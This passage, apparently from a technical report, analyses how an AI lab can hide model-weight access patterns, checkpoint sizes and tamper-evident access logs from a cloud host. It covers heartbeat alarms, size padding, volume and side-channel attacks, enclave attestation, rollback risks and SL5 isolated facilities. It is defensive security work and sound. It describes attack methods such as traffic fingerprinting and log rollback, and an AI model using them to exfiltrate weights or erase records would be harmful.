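2. At each heartbeat, it encrypts the whole buffer again and sends it, even if there are no alerts.
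3. Alerts stay in the buffer until newer ones overwrite them, so each alert normally goes out several times and can survive a blocked message.
4. The receiver checks the sequence numbers. It raises an alarm if any are missing or if the heartbeats stop.

As in Schneier and Kelsey's method, the changing key protects earlier alerts from an intruder who takes over the machine. If the intruder floods the buffer with harmless messages to push those alerts out, this leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. Stopping the heartbeats also raises an alarm, but network failures can cause false alarms.

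The buffer has to be large enough for busy periods. If it holds T alerts and the machine produces at most τ alerts a second, a heartbeat at least every T/τ seconds sends each alert before a newer one overwrites it. A 1 KB buffer with room for eight short alerts, sent every second, can handle eight alerts a second. If the machine produced only two a second, each alert would be sent four times.

For the example lab, the options compare as follows:

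| Method | Longest normal wait | Daily traffic through the host | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm reads the log, one 64 KB upload a minute | 1 minute | 92 MB | Nothing from timing |
| Same, one upload every 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 553 MB | Nothing from timing |
| Same, one upload every second | 1 second | 5.5 GB | Nothing from timing |
| 1 KB heartbeat every second, beside the one-minute log | 1 second | 178 MB | Nothing unless the heartbeats stop |
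| Immediate alert through the host | Almost none | 92 MB plus the alerts | When each alert occurs |
| Immediate alert over another channel | Almost none | 92 MB | Nothing from the alert |

The heartbeat delivers an alarm as quickly as uploading the log every second would, with about a thirtieth of the traffic, because an alarm needs only a few bytes. Uploading the log faster only when something looks suspicious would alert the host, which can see the rate change.

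The last option seems best for the key server. The server is on the lab's premises and receives each request before it releases a key, so it can check for suspicious patterns itself and alert the security team over a network that doesn't pass through the host. Whoever runs that network can see when alerts are sent, unless the lab uses a heartbeat there too.

Rented machines that hold decrypted weights usually have no connection except through the host, so they need the heartbeat. The heartbeat hides an alarm only until the lab reacts. If the security team shuts down 200 machines a minute after the alarm, the host will know that something went wrong, but by then stopping the theft is more important than hiding the alarm.

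## What file sizes still reveal

The lab can make every log upload the same size, but a checkpoint's size depends on the model. Encryption doesn't hide that size, and dividing the file into equal blocks only rounds it up to a whole number of blocks. Aviv and colleagues point out that even with an ordinary ORAM, the host can count the blocks a client fetches for each file.

With 4 MB blocks, the host sees 250,000 block reads when the lab loads a 1 TB checkpoint and 500,000 when it loads a 2 TB one. If all twelve of the example lab's checkpoints differ in size, the host can identify the checkpoint from one complete read, which gives it up to log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information.

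The leak is often smaller in practice because checkpoints from one training run usually have the same size. Training changes the parameters' values but not their number. If the twelve came from four runs with three checkpoints each, a complete read would reveal which run the file came from (2 bits) but not which checkpoint it was.

### Padding the twelve checkpoints

The remedy is *padding*, which means adding meaningless data until files of different lengths look alike. Suppose the twelve checkpoints measure 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 3.2 and 4.0 TB, which adds up to 24 TB. A scheme that leaves n different sizes reveals at most log₂ n bits per load on average:

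| Padded sizes | Total stored | Largest increase for one file | Different sizes | Average leak, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 24 TB | – | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| 1, 2 or 4 TB | 31 TB | 82% | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| 2 or 4 TB | 32 TB | 100% | 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 TB for all | 48 TB | 300% | 1 | 0 bits |

Padding everything to 4 TB hides size completely, but it doubles the storage. It also slows loading, since at 10 GB a second the smallest checkpoint takes 400 seconds instead of 100.

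Three size classes require less padding, but they don't protect all checkpoints equally. Only one checkpoint is in the 1 TB class, so the host can identify it whenever the lab loads it. Padding it to 2 TB would add one terabyte and make it the same size as seven others.

*Optimally Hiding Object Sizes with Constrained Padding* (Reed and Reiter, 2021) shows how to choose the classes from the actual sizes when no file may grow by more than a factor c. If the lab can't predict how often it will read each file, it takes the largest file and pads every file at least 1/c as large to match it, then repeats this with the remaining files. For c = 2, five of the checkpoints grow to 4 TB and seven to 1.9 TB, for a total of 33.3 TB and a leak of at most 1 bit. If the lab knows it reads all twelve equally often, a second algorithm picks classes of 2 and 4 TB, which reveal 0.92 bits on average.

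Reed and Reiter also consider padding a file differently each time someone requests it. In their tests, this revealed less about a single download than fixed padding did. But it suits a lab less well, because the host sees the same checkpoint downloaded many times and can average out the randomness.

Padding hides a checkpoint's size only if the lab follows a few rules. The lab has to add the padding before encryption, or the host may see where the real data ends. Every machine has to download the padding too, because stopping early reveals the true length. If the lab splits checkpoints into pieces, every checkpoint should have the same number of pieces, all the same size. In an ORAM, the lab can make dummy reads instead of storing padding, although each dummy read takes as much work as a real one.

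None of this hides how many checkpoints exist. To hide the number, the lab could keep sixteen files of 4 TB, fill four of them with random data, and overwrite one of those four when it saves a new checkpoint. The host would still see the overwriting unless the lab rewrote files on a fixed schedule.

### Padmé

Padding to powers of two can nearly double a file. Nikitin, Barman and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs*, designed a cheaper scheme called Padmé. It is part of a format for encrypted files that look like random data to anyone without the key. For a file of L bytes, Padmé calculates

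E = ⌊log₂ L⌋ and S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It then rounds L up to the next multiple of 2^(E−S). A 9-byte file has E = 3 and S = 2, so it grows to the next multiple of 2, which is 10 bytes. That increase of 11.1% is the largest that Padmé ever causes. The maximum falls as files get larger, roughly in line with 1/(2 log₂ L).

If M is the size of the largest file, Padmé reveals on the order of log log M bits, while padding to fixed blocks reveals on the order of log M. A file of up to 4 TB has 4 trillion possible lengths, which Padmé reduces to about 1,300.

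Nikitin and colleagues tested the padding scheme on 56,517 Ubuntu software packages and 191,250 YouTube videos. Padding reduced the share of files with a unique size from 83% to 3% for the packages and from 87% to 3% for the videos. It made files 2% to 4% larger on average, compared with 43% to 47% for padding to the next power of two.

Padmé would do almost nothing to hide which of the twelve checkpoints the lab loads. A 2 TB file has E = 40 and S = 6, so Padmé rounds it up to a multiple of 2³⁴ bytes, or about 17 GB. The checkpoints differ by at least 100 GB, so their padded sizes all differ too, and the host still learns which one was loaded, which is 3.6 bits of information. Reed and Reiter found the same problem when Padmé padded each of ten images, from 2.5 to 34 MB, to a different size. Padmé works only when many files have similar sizes, and a lab has few checkpoints.

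Rounding up a file's length hides its last digits and adds less than 1.6% to a file of about 17 GB. An exact byte count might let the host test guesses about the number and width of a model's layers. From the rounded size of 17 GB, the host can still estimate the number of parameters to within about 1%, but many architectures would fit that size.

### What size discloses about a model

A checkpoint's size can be sensitive even if the host doesn't care which of the twelve it is. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post from the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, describes the size of the weights as potentially "highly sensitive" and lists it among the details that make labs reluctant to give auditors deeper access.

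The host can divide the size by the number of bytes per parameter, but it has to guess that number. A training checkpoint may also contain *optimiser data*, which the training software needs in order to resume where it stopped. In one common arrangement, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight itself and 12 more for a high-precision copy and two running averages. A 2 TB file could therefore contain very different models:

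| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 4 trillion |
| 8-bit weights | 1 | 2 trillion |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 1 trillion |
| 16-bit weights and optimiser data | 14 | 143 billion |

Comparing the sizes of two related files removes much of this ambiguity. If a 1 TB file appears a week after a 4 TB one, the lab may have compressed a finished model from 16 bits per weight to 4 to make it cheaper to run. If the second file is one seventh the size of the first, the lab has probably dropped the optimiser data, which suggests that training is over. These examples are hypothetical, but a host that trains models itself could easily do the arithmetic.

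File sizes can also reveal fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Many methods save only a small set of changes, called an *adapter*, and load it together with the original model. A common type stores the change to a d × d matrix as two thin matrices of d × r numbers each, so the adapter is about 2r/d times the size of the weights it modifies. With d = 16,384 and r = 16, that is 1/512, or about 4 GB for a 2 TB model. A host that sees thirty such files beside one large one can guess that the lab maintains thirty specialised versions, and it can see which version each job loads.

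Padding a 4 GB adapter to 4 TB would waste almost 4 TB of storage. The lab could instead pad all adapters to 8 GB and accept that the host can tell them from full models. Or it could keep them on its own premises, since a hundred adapters take up only 400 GB. Padmé would become useful if the lab had thousands of adapters in many sizes.

### Identifying encrypted videos by their volume

Video streaming provides the best demonstration of how much data volume can reveal. In *Endangered Privacy*, Björklund and Duvignau (2025) identified encrypted videos from a catalogue of more than 240,000, which combined the complete libraries of Amazon Prime Video, Max and the Swedish service SVT Play.

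Streaming services cut each video into segments of a few seconds. A busy scene needs more data than a still one, so every video has a characteristic sequence of segment sizes. Any viewer's software can look up these sizes, so Björklund and Duvignau could collect 3 million sequences, one for each video at each picture quality, without watching the videos. They then recorded a viewer's encrypted traffic, measured the bursts of data and searched the collection for the closest match. This method identified the video correctly more than 99.5% of the time and needed 60 to 90 seconds of traffic. It also worked when the viewer used a VPN, which hides the address of the streaming service.

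The attack needs a reference collection. No outsider has one for unreleased checkpoints, but the host can build one by recording the size of every file it sees the lab load. A single size can be enough to identify one of twelve checkpoints, whereas identifying one of 240,000 videos takes a long sequence of sizes. The 99.5% therefore doesn't carry over to weights as a success rate, but an unpadded checkpoint of unusual size is easier to recognise than a video.

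Backup software can give the host a sequence of sizes for each file. Some programs cut files into chunks at points that depend on the content, so that after a small edit they need to upload only the few chunks that changed. Alexeev, Percival and Zhang (2025), in *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking*, treated the backup server as the attacker and tested a library of 10,000 songs. The sizes of the first two or three compressed chunks identified most of the songs. Secret settings are supposed to make the cuts unpredictable, but Alexeev and colleagues found ways to recover those settings in three backup programs.

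With this attack, the host can recognise only files it already has. It could learn that a lab keeps a copy of a competitor's openly released model, but not what an unreleased checkpoint contains. A lab can avoid the attack by cutting files into fixed-size chunks. The lab would lose little, because further training changes nearly all of the weights and leaves few identical chunks to reuse.

Searches of the log can also leak volume. Poddar, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Practical Volume-Based Attacks on Encrypted Databases* how a server can work out a search term from the number of results alone, even if an ORAM hides which results it returns. The server adds files that contain chosen words, withholds its answer so that the user's software repeats the search, and watches how the number of results changes. Fewer than five repetitions are enough to identify a search term from an English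 dictionary. Poddar and colleagues carried out the attack in minutes on the real Gmail web client, using a simulated malicious server.

The method is of little use against weights, because nobody searches them by keyword and the host can't add files that the lab would accept. The access log is more exposed, because an insider working with the host could harmlessly access checkpoint 7 a few hundred times, and the host could then see whether an investigator's next search returned a few hundred extra records. The lab prevents this by searching its own copy of the log.

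### Making room for a growing log

The size of the log can show how busy the lab has been. ObliviSync hides the size of individual uploads, but a log that only grows will eventually fill any fixed store. Under the one-quarter rule, a store of 1,024 files of 1 MB has room for 256 MB of current data. At 5 MB a day, the example lab would reach that limit after 51 days. The tests suggest it could fill a third of the store, which would take 68 days.

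Suppose the lab adds another 1,024 files each time it reaches the limit. The host then learns from each expansion that the lab has written another 256 MB of records. If one expansion comes after 51 days and the next comes 32 days later, the host can calculate that the log grew by 8 MB a day in the second period, and that accesses rose from 5,000 a day to about 8,000. The host learns only an average, but it could reveal a busy month before a launch.

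Adding files on a fixed schedule avoids this. A month of 31 days produces 155 MB of records, so the lab could add 620 files on the first of every month, whether or not it needs them. Doubling that to 1,240 files would leave room for 10,000 accesses a day and add only 1.24 GB a month. The lab should leave ample room from the start, because the host would notice a later change to the schedule. If the log outgrows the store anyway, the lab should let records wait longer rather than add files early.

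The simpler design, with one new 64 KB file a minute, already grows on a calendar.

### Archiving old records

The lab could move old records out of the store instead of enlarging it. On the first of each month, the writing client would copy the records from the month before last into one encrypted archive file and remove them from the live store. The host couldn't see the removal, because ObliviSync only marks the old data as out of date and overwrites it later.

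Each archive must be the same size, because an unpadded archive of 248 MB would show that the month had 248,000 accesses. A fixed size of 310 MB leaves room for twice the usual number of records, and any excess can wait for the next archive. The lab must also archive records on the scheduled date. If it did so whenever the live store filled up, the timing would reveal as much as expansion on demand does.

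| Method | Space on the host after two years | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sized store from the start | 14.6 GB | The capacity the lab planned for |
| 1,024 more files when needed | About 15 GB | The average access rate between expansions |
| 620 more files every month | 14.9 GB | The capacity the lab planned for |
| Live store with monthly archives | About 9 GB | The capacity the lab planned for, and any later read of an archive |

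Archiving needs the least space because only the live store has to stay three-quarters empty. That store must hold up to two months of records, which takes about 1,240 files. Aviv and colleagues tested a store of fixed size, so the lab would be adding the monthly expansion and the archives itself.

The lab can also put archives in storage that forbids overwriting, which it can't do with ObliviSync's live files. It can encrypt each archive under the key that the three trustees share, so that the security team loses access to old records as they leave the live store.

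However, the host can see when someone fetches an archive. If an investigator downloads only the file for March, the host learns which month is under investigation, and an intruder or accomplice at the host could warn the person responsible. The investigator should use the copies at the lab's own sites or, if those are lost, download every archive, which is about 7.4 GB for two years of records.

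## What changes when the host also runs the model

Padding and fixed schedules disguise what a storage host sees. But many labs also rent the processors that run their models, often from the same company, which then has a second way to observe their activity.

### The case against hiding storage accesses

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The host knows which machines it rents to the lab, and when each job starts and stops.
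2. It can tell from outside what kind of work the machines are doing.
3. A machine has to load a model's weights before it can run the model.
4. The host can therefore infer most accesses from the jobs, so the lab gains little by hiding its reads or its log.

The host can observe a lot. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an analysis of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, reports that these companies already collect customers' network addresses and access times, the hardware each customer requests, hours of use, power consumption and traffic between machines.

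The type of work is also hard to hide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only a probe around the power cables of a single chip, and separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Both teams wanted to help regulators find hidden training, but a curious host could take the same measurements. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

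However, neither experiment identified which model was running. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a host currently can't determine that without seeing the customer's code or data. Many accesses also involve no rented processor at all:

| Event | What the host learns from its processors | What hidden reads and a hidden log still protect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 machines start to serve a model | The time, the number of machines and perhaps the model's size | Which checkpoint it is, if several have the same size |
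| A researcher copies a checkpoint to the lab's own machines | Nothing | Which checkpoint the researcher copied, and when |
| The lab backs up a checkpoint | Nothing | Which checkpoint the lab wants to keep |
| One of forty people starts a job through a shared service | That the service started a job | Who started it and who approved it |
| One company stores the weights and another runs them | The storage company learns nothing | The lab's activity, as far as the storage company is concerned |

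The objection is therefore strong for serving but weak for research copies and backups. It also fails for records about individuals, because the host bills an account and may never learn which employee ran a job. Using several hosts splits the evidence among them, although they could pool it.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Encrypted storage doesn't protect weights in use, because the processor needs them decrypted. Enclaves are meant to protect them during use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The *model owner* has the weights, the *data owner* sends prompts and receives answers, and the *service provider* supplies the machines. For the example lab, the service provider is the host. None of the three should have to trust the others with its secrets.

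The threat model assumes an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the storage, the network and the rest of the enclave's machine. The goal is to make attacks uneconomical, not impossible. The paper covers only running finished models and warns that an insecure backup could defeat the whole arrangement.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), which applies enclaves to safety audits, explains where the chip's keys come from. Combined with the key-release procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the process works like this:

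1. **Identity.** Each chip derives a private signing key from secrets inside it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Memory.** When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the start-up code, the operating system and the program.
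4. **Report.** The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the new public key.
5. **Key release.** The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If they all match, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report.
6. **Loading.** The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights.

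If the host starts an altered program, the hashes differ and the server refuses.

A matching hash is of little use unless someone has examined the program it identifies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the parties each compile the same source code and check that the results are identical. When the lab finds a flaw, it must also remove the vulnerable versions from its approved list, or an attacker could start one and obtain the key.

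The key server can run in three places:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service | It may already support attestation | The host could bypass the rules, and an intruder with the lab's administrator account could change them |
| A machine that the lab owns | The host can't change the rules | The lab has to secure the connection and build software that checks reports correctly |
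| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may not survive a restart |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key server to run inside the enclave. Wherever the server runs, they advise logging each time it is used to decrypt weights. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the server offline except when the lab needs to load the model.

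### Letting the enclave write the access record

If the key server runs inside the enclave, the key's release isn't visible to any outside server, so the enclave's own software has to write the access record. A lab could approve only programs that store a record before decrypting any weights. The attestation report would then also show that the logging code was running.

This could also narrow one of the gaps in logging at key release: people can copy decrypted weights without requesting another key. The approved program can either have no function for exporting weights, so its users can't copy them, or record every export. Both guarantees depend on the program having no exploitable bugs.

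*PS-UIE* (2026) shows how to protect such a log even from the operating system in the same enclave. The system checks whether each program may run in a protected virtual machine. A small monitor, isolated from Linux, records each decision and adds the record's hash to a register in a virtual security chip. The register's value depends on all the records and their order, like the last hash in a hash chain. Linux passes the log to the verifier but cannot alter it without detection. A lab would need to adapt the monitor to record weight loads instead of program launches.

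An enclave can also keep track of the log's latest state. Shiina and colleagues note that some systems rely on this to prevent rollbacks and split views, so readers don't have to compare tree heads. But the guarantee applies to one log at a time and doesn't ensure that the log is complete.

The log is vulnerable when its enclave restarts. *The Forking Way* (2024) explains that an enclave reloading its saved data can't distinguish the newest version from an older one, because both decrypt correctly. Suppose the host stops the example lab's enclave when the log has 135,000 records and restarts it with a week-old copy of the disk. The log would resume at 100,000 records, and the enclave would not detect that 35,000 were missing. Two copies of the same program on one machine can also open the same saved data, so the host could make them continue the log separately.

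*Rollbaccine* (2025) presents a general defence that copies disk writes to other machines. To save time, it waits for the copy only when a program has marked a write as having to survive a crash, and sends the rest in the background. An access record would need that mark. Because the log is so small, the lab could instead store the newest tree head on its own premises and refuse to let an enclave resume from an older one.

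### Proving which weights the enclave loaded

Attestation measures what a machine starts with, but an enclave usually loads its weights later. A valid report may therefore show that approved software is running without showing which weights it uses. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, solves this with a Merkle tree:

1. Before the enclave starts, software divides the model files into 4 KB blocks and computes a root hash over them.
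2. The lab or Tinfoil puts the root hash into the start-up settings of the enclave's operating system. The hardware measures these settings, so the attestation report covers the root.
3. Whenever a program reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root. If the block doesn't match, the program receives an error instead of the data.

The report covers weights that the enclave has not yet loaded. Checking a signature only once, after download, would be weaker because a malicious host could change the weights on disk afterwards.

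The hash tree adds about 0.8% to a model's size, or 16 GB for a 2 TB checkpoint. In Tinfoil's tests, reading the files from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the hash checks. With the same slowdown, the example lab's 200-second load would take six minutes. The checks don't slow a model once it is in the AI chip's memory.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which the software hashes all the weights once at start-up and refers to that hash in its later statements. This is just as safe if the copy it hashes is already in protected memory, where the host can't change it.

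Either hash would make an access record more useful, because an auditor could check that someone had loaded the original checkpoint 7 and not a modified version.

Tinfoil's arrangement, however, could let the host recognise repeated loads of the same checkpoint, even if an ORAM hid the reads. A checkpoint's root hash is the same every time, and the host can read it in the start-up settings of the machines it starts. Tinfoil exposes the hash so that customers can verify the model. A lab that wants privacy from its host could instead send the hash through the encrypted channel with the key, and approve only software that checks every block against the hash. The report would then cover the checking code but not identify the checkpoint. This variant is an extrapolation from Tinfoil's design.

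### What enclaves leave visible

An enclave protects the contents of memory, but it does not hide when a job starts, how much power the job uses or how much data it receives. Using enclaves therefore does not resolve the objection about serving.

The host may also learn which memory addresses a program reads. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the *tokenizer*, the software that converts a prompt into the numbered pieces of text that a model processes. The tokenizer looks up these pieces in tables. An enclave encrypts the tables, but earlier research had reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals from the pattern of lookups alone.

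A conventional tree-based ORAM hides the pattern, but it made the tokenizer 19 times slower and roughly tripled the average wait for a model's first output. OTRO is much faster because the tables never change, so it can keep several copies in different random orders and reshuffle used ones in the background. For prompts of realistic length, the wait with OTRO was about the same as without protection in most of the models tested. The host can still see a prompt's length, when it arrives and how long the model takes to process it.

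OTRO's approach wouldn't suit the weights, because each extra copy of a 2 TB checkpoint takes another 2 TB. The underlying leak matters more for searches of the access log, because the host might learn which records an investigator's search touched, even if the search ran inside a rented enclave. Scanning the whole log every time would avoid this, and the example lab's log is small enough to do so.

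The weights face a different risk in the AI chips. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that current chips restrict who can read their memory but hold the weights there unencrypted. Someone with physical access who got around the restriction could copy the weights without requesting a key or leaving an access record. The protected area also extends only as far as the chipmaker's own connections, so traffic between racks may need separate encryption. *CloakLM* puts the delay that enclaves add at about 10% to 20%, which discourages using enclaves in services that need fast responses.

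CloakLM scatters the weights across the chip's memory so that a stolen copy is hard to reassemble. It caused no measurable slowdown in tests. Jain and colleagues say it aims to make attacks harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They also assume that the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine between customers, is trustworthy. CloakLM might hinder a technician who tampers with the hardware, but it offers no protection against a host that uses its control of the hypervisor.

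### Keeping the log on the lab's own machines

The lab could avoid some of these problems by keeping the log only at its three sites. It would then not need ObliviSync, dummy uploads or padding to hide the log from the host.

The main costs are the staff and engineering needed to keep the servers secure and available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list risks for a key server on the lab's own machines, and these would largely apply to the log too. Messages from rented machines cross an outside network, and the lab must build the server securely and check attestation reports correctly.

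The lab also loses a copy that its own insiders can't easily delete. It could replace that copy by sending tree heads to outside witnesses and giving an auditor an encrypted archive every month.

But the host would still see reads of the weights. If a rented machine requests a key from the lab's key server, the host also carries that request and can time it. Keeping the 24 TB of checkpoints on the lab's premises would also hide research copies and backups, but not loads onto rented processors.

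### Moving the weights into private facilities

The more radical solution is to run the models on the lab's own isolated machines. The March 2026 draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes how a lab could do this for its most sensitive models. An industry task force wrote it to prepare labs for attacks by the most capable states.

The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights stay in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building and are much larger than the hardware enclaves described above. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers can't write and run code interactively. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. The draft also requires continuous attestation checks with tamper-evident logging, so a lab would still need a log even with no separate host to hide it from.

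Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, but the draft doesn't specify the exact limit. To make stealing a 0.5 TB compressed model take at least a year, the example lab would have to cap outgoing traffic at about 16 KB a second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 4,000 tokens of text a second. ObliviSync's 67 KB a second would be about four times the limit, but the simpler design with one 64 KB log file a minute would use only 7% of it.

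Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is a serious obstacle to training one model across several buildings, which normally involves exchanging very large updates frequently. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible, and mentions daily deliveries of updates on physical media as a speculative alternative. The isolated network is for development and internal use, so a lab would also need other facilities to serve the public.

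Several other requirements will take years to meet. Chipmakers must add protections that current AI chips lack, and buildings need shielding against electromagnetic leaks and continuous barriers in the walls, floor and ceiling. The task force is unsure whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. It hopes labs will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding" and considers them unlikely without support from the US government. It recommends starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. RAND's design for secure inference data centres is also meant only for running finished models, so a lab could protect a few of them this way well before it could move all its training.
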